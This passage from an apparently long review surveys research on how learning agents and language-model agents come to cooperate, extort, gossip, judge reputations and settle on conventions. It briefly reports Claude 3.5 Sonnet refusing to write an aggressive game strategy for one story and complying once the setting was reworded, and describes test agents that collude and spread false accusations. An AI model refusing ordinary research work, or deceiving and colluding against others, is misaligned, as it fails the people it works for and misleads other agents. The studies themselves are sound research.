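Learning changes this, because each agent faces an opponent that rewards cooperation. Suppose one of the two starts to forgive one defection in ten. Its payoff rises from 0 to 0.14 per round, and the other's rises to 0.27. If both forgive at this rate, each earns 0.33. Each is still more likely to cooperate after the other cooperates than after it defects, by 0.7, so both can gain by cooperating more. The PPI agents développed cooperation in this way. They drew each other into more cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then made both more cooperative from the start.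 The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but on some of the five seeds they fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

In the mixed pool, all of these steps happen at once. The fixed opponents keep the learners adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by other learners. Games from early in training support this account. Against another learner, both PPI and A2C agents began by trying to extort, and cooperation rose as the game went on. Against fixed agents that played nothing like tit-for-tat, they mostly defected. These games are the best evidence that the staged experiments describe what happens in the mixed pool, since each stage on its own shows only that its step is possible.

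The mechanism also explains why cooperation collapsed when labels told agents which kind of opponent they faced. A labelled agent can learn one way of playing against fixed agents and another against learners, so it doesn't need to adapt during the game, and other learners can't exploit that adaptation to extort it. If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to agents that can recognise each other.

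Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has stable points, at which each network's predictions fit the games that its own behaviour produces. Their theorems don't show that these points are cooperative, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the experiments. An agent at a stable point can predict the games it actually plays perfectly and still be wrong about moves it never makes. For example, two agents that always defect would be at a stable point if each expected nothing good from cooperating.

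### Learning-aware agents and naive learners

The idea that mutual extortion can turn into cooperation comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). The study used the same payoffs and two kinds of agent. A naive learner updates its strategy often and treats its opponent as part of a fixed environment. A learning-aware agent updates less often and tries to maximise its reward over many of the naive learner's updates, so it benefits from steering what the naive learner learns.

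In exact calculations with strategies that remember one round, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they became cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues then found, over 32 random seeds, that learning-aware agents reached cooperation when they trained with both naive learners and each other, but stayed in mutual defection when they trained only with each other. Without naive learners, an agent never sees an opponent change its strategy in response to what the agent does. It therefore can't learn that defecting makes others less cooperative later, or that something like tit-for-tat would make them more cooperative.

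Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed pool, because an agent that always defects can gain by sometimes rewarding a naive learner for cooperating. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent that departs from it slightly can more quickly teach naive learners to cooperate. The agents that did so still cooperated fully with each other.

Meulemans and colleagues repeated the experiment with sequence models that processed 20 short games in a row, and three quarters of their opponents were naive learners. The learning-aware agents again cooperated with each other but kept extorting naive learners, which could not extort them in return. The learning-aware agents defected little at first, then exploited the naive learner once it had become cooperative.

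The sequence models also needed a correct way to credit moves. A naive learner updated its strategy after a batch of 16 parallel games, so a single move affected the current game and, through the update, all 16 later ones. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives the current game 16 times too much weight in this setting, which obscures the benefit of teaching the learner. Agents trained with M-FOS ended up defecting.

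The same analysis helps to explain why an older method, LOLA, produced cooperation. Foerster and colleagues, whose ordinary gradient learners almost always defected, also built LOLA agents, which simulate an opponent's next learning steps and choose their own updates to influence those steps. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised when these agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA leads to cooperation if the agent looks only a few steps ahead, because the simulated opponent then still resembles a real LOLA agent, which resists extortion. When the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated opponent becomes a naive learner that gives in. Both agents then learn to extort, and they earn little because neither backs down.

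LOLA has to assume how its opponent learns, and the assumption is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. Meulemans and colleagues' method doesn't need the opponent's learning rule, but it does need separate groups of fast, naive learners and slow, learning-aware ones. Weis and colleagues' method needs neither the learning rule nor separate groups, because each agent is both kinds of learner. It adapts within a game, as a naive learner does over many games, and its weight updates teach it to extort other agents that adapt. An ordinary method such as A2C is then enough to train it. The fixed opponents only keep the learners adaptable, whereas the fixed agents in populations that learn together cooperate, which gives learners a direct reason to cooperate too.

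### When the extortioner does not adapt

The route from extortion to cooperation requires both players to make concessions, but an extortioner with a fixed strategy never makes any. An adaptable agent that meets the extortioner from the earlier example scores highest by cooperating in every round, which earns it 0.6 and the extortioner 1.2. A longer memory doesn't help the agent, because Press and Dyson prove that a player gains nothing by remembering more than one round if its opponent remembers only one. They also simulated opponents that improved their score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponents always ended at 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

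Weis and colleagues measured this weakness only in the agent trained against fixed strategies. They didn't test the cooperative agents from the mixed pool against a new extortioner. Those agents probably have the same weakness, since mixed training works by keeping them adaptable.

An agent can protect itself from extortion by refusing to adapt. Chen and Fu describe "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner gets its highest payoff by offering an equal split. Generous tit-for-tat is an example in the game used here. Against an agent that always plays this strategy, with a 30% chance of forgiving a defection, an extortioner that returns 80% of cooperation earns 0.82 per round, and a greedier one that returns 60% earns 0.72. A fair player that returns all of it earns 1, so an extortioner that learns will become fairer.

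However, if the extortioner never changes, the agent that refuses earns 0.41 per round, when it could have earned 0.6 by giving in. The better choice depends on whether the extortioner will learn from being refused, and the agent can't find this out within one game if the extortioner updates only between games. An agent that looks for the best reply within each game gives in whether or not the extortioner would learn.

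Chen and Fu cite experiments in which people resisted an extortionate computer program by withholding cooperation, which reduced their own payoffs and reduced the program's even more. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, more than half of the extortioners averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation gives. Perhaps people see less point in punishing an opponent they don't expect to change.

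### Whether the result extends to foundation models

Weis and colleagues suggest that their method could scale to foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots and other AI agents. These models already adapt to what is in their context, and their training data contain varied behaviour. The method also needs no special mechanism for modelling how other agents learn.

The experiments are far smaller, using networks with 128 hidden units that play one game with one opponent at a time. In a larger group, an agent often can't reward one member without rewarding the others, so it would be harder to extort a particular member. Meulemans and colleagues also tried a richer game, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5 × 4 grid. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed pool shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods.

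Larger models might even cooperate less. Every game has exactly 100 rounds, but Weis and colleagues treat it as endless because networks this small behave as if it were. A larger model could count the rounds and defect in the last one, when its opponent can no longer respond. If both players expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 language models on a 10-round dilemma and found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round 9 and defected in round 10.

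The variety in a foundation model's training data is also different from the variety in this pool. Weis and colleagues chose the fixed strategies, the proportion of games against them and the lack of labels, and their agents earned rewards from opponents that responded to them. A model that learns to predict text sees many kinds of behaviour, but nobody in the text responds to what the model does. (Varied opponents don't guarantee cooperation in any case, as Madhushani and colleagues found when their newcomer learned to defect against every partner in the prisoner's dilemma.)

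Existing language models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In a test of 25 models given the same prompt, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Showing a model more past rounds can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time when it saw one past round and 25.3% when it saw 80, while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds they saw.

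The mechanism depends on agents giving in to extortion, but some language models also resist it. In *SODE* (2026), models trained to reason step by step ended close to mutual defection against an extortionate opponent. Models trained only to follow instructions varied more, and Llama tended to cooperate more with an extortioner than with a generous opponent. If reasoning models refuse to be extorted, other agents have less to gain from learning to extort them, and the pressure that moved the small networks away from defection may be missing.

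Varied opponents can also do harm if a model meets them only after training. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), adding agents that persistently tended to defect lowered GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 0.954 to 0.830 over five rounds. The rate includes the added agents' moves, so it isn't clear how much the other agents' behaviour changed.

None of these studies trained language models in a mixed pool, so they don't refute the claim, but they do suggest that in-context learning and varied training data aren't enough by themselves. A direct test would train language models against both learning and fixed opponents, with and without labels, and vary the length of the game so that the models can't plan for the last round.

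No one appears to have published an independent replication of the 2026 experiments yet. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has a similar aim, since its agents must learn to cooperate without choosing partners or changing their rewards. But it gives the agent an explicit model of its opponent, with learned cooperative and adversarial strategies that the agent uses to induce cooperation, so it doesn't test whether a varied pool is enough without such a model.

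## Societies of language models playing a donation game

A language model can play these games without being trained on them if a prompt describes the rules and asks for a decision. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) built small societies of such models that pass strategies from one generation to the next. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In every round, half of them are donors, and each donor gives any share of its holdings to a recipient, who receives twice the amount given. Donors and recipients then swap roles and get new partners. No two agents meet twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. A donor sees what share its recipient gave in the previous round, what share the agent who received that gift had given the round before, and so on for at most three rounds.

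The richer half of the agents survives. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and each writes a one-sentence strategy. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Every agent in a society used the same model.

Unlike a Q-learner, each agent keeps the same strategy for the whole game, and the model's weights never change. Only the text of the strategies changes between generations, through selection and rewriting. One first-generation Claude strategy began by giving 40% and then matched the average of the donations it saw. A strategy from the tenth generation began at 62%, weighted the three observed donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and gave less to agents that had recently given under 24%. It also included a rule to raise donations in the final 14% of rounds, which was useless because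 the agents never knew how many rounds were left.

### Final scores and the spread between runs

Claude's societies ended up the richest, followed by Gemini's and then GPT-4o's, and only Claude's average score rose reliably over the generations. Vallinder and Hughes plot the final scores but don't list them. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

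The scores magnify such differences, because each gift doubles and the recipient can pass it on. Under the game's rules, a society whose members always give 20% ends with an average of about 37 units. The average rises to about 390 at 50%, about 3,480 at 75%, and the maximum of 30,720 at 100%.

Three of the five Claude societies became cooperative. Their first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two societies that did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society inevitably ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists. Several Gemini societies improved for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o societies declined.

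Selection works against generosity unless other agents reward it. Survival depends on rank. When a donor gives x units, it loses x and a rival gains 2x, so the gap between them shifts by 3x in the rival's favour. Still, the more generous agents survived more often in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. This suggests that Claude agents directed their gifts towards generous agents.

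Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less so. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, donations will grow even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment. The donation game needs that control too, for instance with survivors picked at random.

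Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the pattern across models. Cutting the record to a single round weakened the rise in cooperation in Claude's societies and removed it in Gemini's. Some of the benefit therefore came from information about earlier donors in the chain, which can help an agent tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

### Punishment that almost nobody used

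In a second version of the game, a donor could punish its recipient by spending x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Claude's societies ended richer on average than in the first version, Gemini's ended much poorer, and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, which destroyed a great deal of wealth. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

Claude agents punished others in 0.06% of encounters, which makes their gain hard to interpret. Each game has 72 encounters, and each generation plays it twice so that nobody benefits from receiving last. Ten generations and five runs therefore give 7,200 encounters and about four punishments, which could hardly have changed behaviour across five societies. The threat of punishment may have mattered, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or the five runs may have started from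 more generous strategies.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents together

Companies have since replaced all three models. Societies of identical models also can't show which kinds of agents exploit others. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead mixed agents with different dispositions. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, 25 of each for every prompt style. GPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

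Selection then acted on the attitudes in populations of 12 agents, each population using strategies from a single language model. For each match, an agent played a strategy picked at random from those with its attitude. After every agent had played every other, a copy of one agent replaced another. The agent to copy was chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the one to replace was chosen at random. This continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

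With GPT-4o's basic prompt, two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each per round, and two aggressive strategies earned 1.81 each. When an aggressive strategy played a cooperative one, the aggressor earned 2.09 and the cooperator 1.55. The aggressor exploited the cooperator but earned less than it would have by cooperating. A player therefore earned more by matching its opponent's strategy, whether that strategy was aggressive or cooperative.

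The outcome depends on which attitude is common. With four agents of each attitude, an aggressive agent's expected total from its 11 matches is 22.8, and a cooperative agent's is 27.2. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude, the totals are nearly equal, at 21.37 and 21.38, so selection favours neither. The simulations closely match these calculations. Aggression took over in 14% of the balanced populations, compared with 33% expected by chance, and in 66% of the populations with an aggressive majority, compared with 67%.

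Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, and both mostly resembled tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for human values may have given the models a cooperative bias. When they asked a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy, aggressive strategies usually did better because they cooperated more. GPT-4o's rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.57 against cooperative ones, which earned 2.53, so almost no exploitation remained.

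*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table gives the share of populations that became entirely aggressive under the basic prompt. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Model | Balanced start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
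| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |

Without noise, the newer models' cooperative and neutral strategies usually recovered from a bad start. Noise removed most of this advantage. Without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted an aggressive majority much better than its predecessor did, but with noise it did worse than its predecessor. Zúñiga Bolívar sees tentative signs that Sonnet 4.6 handles noise better, but bases this on balanced populations, where the difference is not statistically significant.

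The ranking of companies has also changed. GPT-4o did worst in the donation game of Vallinder and Hughes, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models here. The games differ, so the two generations can't be compared directly. Even the comparison with Willis and colleagues is flawed, because they had GPT-4o write all the programs, whereas Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's own model write them. Differences between companies may therefore partly reflect how their models write code.

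Neither study put strategies from different companies' models into one population, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open what would happen. He notes that a 2026 follow-up by Willis's group, with hundreds of agents and cultural evolution, found that newer models made outcomes for the society worse. It is unknown whether the larger population or the different form of selection explains the conflicting results.

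### Gossip among self-interested agents

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record of past gifts. Real agents may have to rely on what others tell them, so Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record with gossip. In their donation game, only the donor and recipient see whether the donor helps. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff. It uses the messages and its own experience to make decisions, and reflects on both after each round. Agents alternate between roles, and no pair meets twice.

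A donor that helps gives up c now, but in the next round it is a recipient, and a good reputation can earn it b. With a discount factor of γ, helping is worthwhile when γb is at least c. This requires that messages are informative, that donors refuse known defectors, and that the game has no known last round, because defection in that round could spread to earlier ones. Without gossip, cooperation fails because no future donor learns what an agent did. Even with gossip, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

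Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs per setting and a discount factor of 0.99. They sorted the models into chat models and reasoning models, the latter meant to work through a problem before answering. These are the shares of donors that helped in the game without a known end:

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | Chat | 0% | 94% |
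| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model. The three lowest results have standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points, so cooperation in those cases varied widely between runs. With gossip, reasoning and chat models cooperated about equally on average. But when the game had a known end, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating although it didn't benefit them. Reasoning models also criticised defectors more often, whereas chat models tended to comment neutrally.

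The reputation scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, although the prompt described the game as endless. The results therefore show that models will cooperate when they expect reputations to matter later, but not that gossip can sustain cooperation over hundreds of rounds.

Zhu and colleagues also introduced agents that tried to abuse the system. One always defected and posted nothing, and the others helped it less and less as criticism of it accumulated. In a harder test, two colluders always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they checked the messages against their own experience.

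Cooperation dropped sharply when just a 1 or 0 replaced the messages, unless the agents had been told which number was good. The Q-learners of Anastassacos and colleagues had the same difficulty agreeing on what a label meant. Words like "generous" and "selfish" already have a shared meaning from the model's training data, so the agents don't need to agree on one. Several models still did worse with numbers even when they knew which was good, so the messages probably convey something more, such as the reason for a judgement.

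### Language models as judges of reputation

Gossip protects cooperation only if the agents who spread it judge others well. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) examined the norms that 21 models use to judge people. They generated 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps or refuses to help another, who already has a good or bad reputation, and asked each model whether the first person deserved a good reputation.

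All the models except Llama 2 7B generally judged that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. Most approved of helping them, but varied in whether they also approved of refusing. This places them between image scoring, under which every refusal is bad, and Simple Standing, under which refusing a bad person is acceptable. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, under which helping a bad person is also bad. The gender and cultural background suggested by the names somewhat affected the judgments of nearly all the models, and the setting of the story had a larger effect.

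Pires and colleagues then put these norms into a model of 100 people who imitate successful strategies, at a b/c ratio of 5. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, about 96% of acts were cooperative under Stern Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under Shunning. Most of the language models' norms led to cooperation rates between 50% and 75%.

Stern Judging did far worse when observers formed private opinions, and cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. If two observers disagree about a recipient, they also disagree about anyone who helps that recipient, so a single error can spread. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation but lost little of it when opinions were private. Which model's norm supports the most cooperation therefore depends on whether agents share one reputation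 system. These results are for agents that learn by imitation. Agents that learn from their own payoffs often cooperate less under the same norms.

Instructions can change a model's norm, but sometimes unhelpfully. When Pires and colleagues told models that their judgements influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. With shared reputations, that norm supports less cooperation than Simple Standing. The instruction to maximise cooperation seems to lead models to condemn every refusal to donate, including refusals to help defectors, which keep defection in check.

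The problem is more serious in groups, where nobody can refuse one member without refusing all. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public goods game with three players. Suppose each contribution of 1 is doubled and the pool is split equally. If two good players contribute and a bad one doesn't, the contributors gain 1/3 each and the free-rider gains 4/3. If the good players withhold their contributions, all three get nothing, which leaves each good player 1/3 worse off and the free-rider 4/3 worse off.

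Wei and colleagues found 128 combinations of norm and strategy that kept cooperation high and stable even when contributions were multiplied by only 1.1. In all of them, players contribute if both other players are good, but a good player withholds if exactly one of the others is bad. The norm must classify that refusal as good, or good players would lose their reputation by punishing.

They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge such cases, 50 times each, with the neutral labels X and Y for the two actions. Given only the rules and the players' reputations, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding. They became more willing to approve of punishment when the prompt described successful norms for two players or explained that the norm had to resist free-riding. But the change was largest when both other players had bad reputations, and when only one did,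 the models approved of withholding in a minority of cases.

Wei and colleagues conclude that these models forgive so readily that they cannot protect cooperation in groups. They reached this conclusion by comparing the models' judgements with a theory, not by simulating a population with the models as judges. Strictness is also risky, because under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population with too few good reputations can get stuck with almost everyone in bad standing and nobody able to recover. Occasional mistaken forgiveness helps such a population escape.

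### Moral framing and moral fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues told their agents to pursue their own payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave agents no explicit goal and tested how much a moral setting changes their behaviour. Nine models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game, each in a neutral version and three versions with a moral setting. In the first, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, competitors choose whether to violate their users' privacy. In the third, they choose whether to make a cheaper but environmentally harmful product.

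Every model cooperated more in the moral settings, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, GPT-4o-mini's from 32.8% to 76.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34.0% to 55.8%. The increases were smaller for DeepSeek-R1 (0.7% to 15.3%) and Qwen-3-235B (0% to 7.9%). Cooperation was usually highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy story, although violating privacy harms people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat a business partner better than a competitor. All models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

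The design made it unavoidable that the models that cooperated most earned the least. The opponent in these runs either always cooperated or always defected, so defecting was the best move in every round. Payoff is scaled from the worst to the best available result, which makes it almost exactly 100% minus the cooperation rate. Qwen's 100% payoff in the neutral version therefore shows that it played the best reply to an opponent that never reacts, but not how it would play against one that reciprocates.

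A smaller experiment, the closest of these studies to a mixed society of models, paired four of the models with each other in the environmental story. In its prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o remained fairly cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated little with any opponent and so could exploit the other two. Claude was partly protected because it responded strongly to its opponent's behaviour, especially when the opponent always defected. Each game had only two agents, so an exploited model could not leave or warn others.

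Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a moral story works only while it is in the prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues applied the idea of moral rewards from their simulations to a language model, fine-tuning it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with deontological and utilitarian rewards. The training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games. As in the earlier simulations, there is a drawback. Backmann and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that moral constraints encourage cooperation but can leave a model more exposed to selfish agents. These studies did not test whether fine-tuned models would keep cooperating in a larger society under selection.

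### Recited theory and sensitivity to wording

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so their behaviour in the donation game may reflect textbooks more than a disposition they would show elsewhere. Vallinder and Hughes concede that a game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's. If so, a difference in how two models play might be weak evidence of how they would share a real resource.

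In their third prompt style, Willis and colleagues described a situation such as a trade negotiation without game-theoretic terms, and asked the models for a strategy before revealing the game. The models still produced familiar game-theoretic strategies. This supports the suspicion that they were reciting what they had learned in training, but it also suggests that models recognise the structure behind an unfamiliar story and would apply the same ideas in practice.

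The story can still change the result. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and an aggressive majority, 24% of populations became entirely aggressive under the basic prompt and 65% did under the disguised one. That difference of 41 percentage points is larger than the gap between any two of the four newer models in the same column of the table above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers hiding their findings, but complied once Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

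The exact wording of a prompt seems to affect cooperation much less than the subject of its story. Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for two of their settings in three ways each and gave them to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Rewording changed cooperation by 1.8 percentage points on average, whereas replacing the neutral version with a moral story raised GPT-4o's cooperation by 48 points. This test covers only two models, and a paraphrase keeps the features that a model might recognise.

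Changing the incentives while keeping the story the same is a better test of whether a model responds to incentives. Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor and whether the game had a known end, and reasoning models in particular adjusted their play as game theory predicts. But a model that had memorised the theory would do the same, because both conditions appear explicitly in the prompts. Telling the agents about the equilibria helped some weaker models but wasn't the main source of cooperation, so most models had either learned the relevant theory or could work it out.

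An experimenter can keep agents from relying on what they have read about a game by not telling them which game they are in. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* uses agents that don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around the selection acting on their behaviour. A donation game built the same way would show which dispositions survive when the models can't draw on their reading.

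## How conventions form and how a minority changes them

When agents gain only by matching each other, none has a reason to defect, so the open question is which of several conventions the population will adopt. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) gives a minimal example in which two agents each receive 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they choose different ones. An agent therefore does better by joining the majority, even a slight one.

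In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) asked whether a population would find such a convention without an authority to impose it. Their agents met partners at random and learned privately from their own payoffs. The populations settled on one convention, even when their members used different learning algorithms. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) extended this work by limiting whom an agent could meet.

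Mixing learning rules probably does less harm in the matching game than in a dilemma because the rules lead agents to the same choice. In the public goods game, an imitator and an agent that judges its own options could move in opposite directions. But if 60% of a population chooses A in the matching game, agents that choose A earn more than agents that choose B, and each agent would earn more by choosing A itself, so both kinds of agent move towards A.

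The learning rule can still affect how quickly a convention forms. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, cites several studies in which Q-learners reached conventions more efficiently than other learners. Differences in learning speed can also improve the convention itself. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), agents developed a better shared language when learning speeds varied across the population.

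A population can also settle on a poor convention. In a harder game that Yang and colleagues describe, agents choose between a, b and c, and the payoffs vary at random. On average, two agents earn 10 each if both choose a or both choose c, 7 each if both choose b, −30 each if one chooses a and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Against partners that still choose at random, a and c each earn an average of (10 + 0 − 30) / 3 = −6.7, while b earns 7/3 = 2.3. Early learners therefore have good reason to settle on b. Once they have, an agent that tries a or c alone earns 0 instead of 7. Yang and colleagues report that good conventions form more efficiently when they add supervisors, which collect the experience of a group of agents and send back advice.

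### A few agents that never change

Fixed agents can determine which convention wins, much as fixed discriminators showed Q-learners which reputation label meant "good". Suppose 100 learners are evenly split between A and B, and four fixed agents that always choose A join them. About 52% of the population now chooses A, so choosing A earns slightly more than choosing B, and the learners widen the gap as they adjust.

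An established convention should be much harder for fixed agents to overturn. If all 100 learners choose B, a learner meets one of the four fixed agents in only about 4% of its encounters, so choosing A would earn it −0.92 and choosing B 0.92. Yet in an experiment by Marchant and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, a small number of fixed agents joined a network after a norm had formed, and the whole population eventually switched. Yang and colleagues also cite Franks and colleagues, who found that a few "influencer agents" could steer a population towards a high-quality convention. Malicious or faulty agents could also lead a population to adopt a bad convention.

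An agent with a short memory is easier to convert because it judges the population from a small sample. Suppose each learner follows the majority among its last five partners. If 25% of the population is committed to A and everyone else starts with B, a learner has a 10% chance of having met at least three committed agents among those five. Learners who did switch to A, which raises A's share to 33% and makes further switches more likely. The share then grows to 40%, 49% and 61%, and eventually everyone chooses A. With a committed minority of 15%, A's share stops growing at about 20%, because by then as many learners switch back as switch to A. The tipping point in this calculation is between 16% and 17%.

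Estimates for real groups vary much more. According to Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, theoretical models put the critical share between 10% and 40%, and laboratory experiments with people support 25%. Some observational studies suggest 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, while others report that minorities as small as 0.3% can set off linguistic and social change.

### A naming game by hand

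Researchers often study conventions with the naming game, in which agents have to agree on a name for an object. In the classic version, each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first. A speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it. Here is one possible game with four agents:

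| Encounter | Name spoken | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 speaks to 2 | A (invented) | A | A | – | – |
| 3 speaks to 4 | B (invented) | A | A | B | B |
| 1 speaks to 3 | A | A | A | A, B | B |
| 3 speaks to 4 | A | A | A | A, B | A, B |
| 4 speaks to 2 | A | A | A | A, B | A |
| 1 speaks to 3 | A | A | A | A | A |

After the last encounter every agent has only A, so no other name can return. A won by chance. In the fourth encounter, agent 3 was equally likely to say B. If it had, both agents would have kept only B, because agent 4 already had it, and the group would have been left with two agents with A and two with B. The names are interchangeable, so over many games A and B win equally often.

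### Language models that agree on a name

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a variant of this game. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. When two random agents met, each chose one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five encounters, but the prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a population. An agent could influence others only through its choice of letter, whereas newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game read the strategies of earlier agents.

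Every population reached agreement. Three of the four models needed no more than 15 population rounds, a unit adjusted for the number of agents. The oldest model, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did agents that could choose from all 26 letters. The success rate over time closely followed that of the classic naming game.

The winning letters were not random, however. When the whole alphabet was available, populations settled on A, simply because single agents strongly preferred it from the start. But some letters also won more often when single agents showed no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues examined this with only two letters, Q and M. They also tested how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention once everyone had adopted it. The results were:

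| Model | Single agents that first choose M | Populations that settle on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |

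None of the first choices differed significantly from 50%. Llama 3 agents chose Q slightly more often at first, yet all their populations settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker than for the Llama models, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

### Where the collective bias comes from

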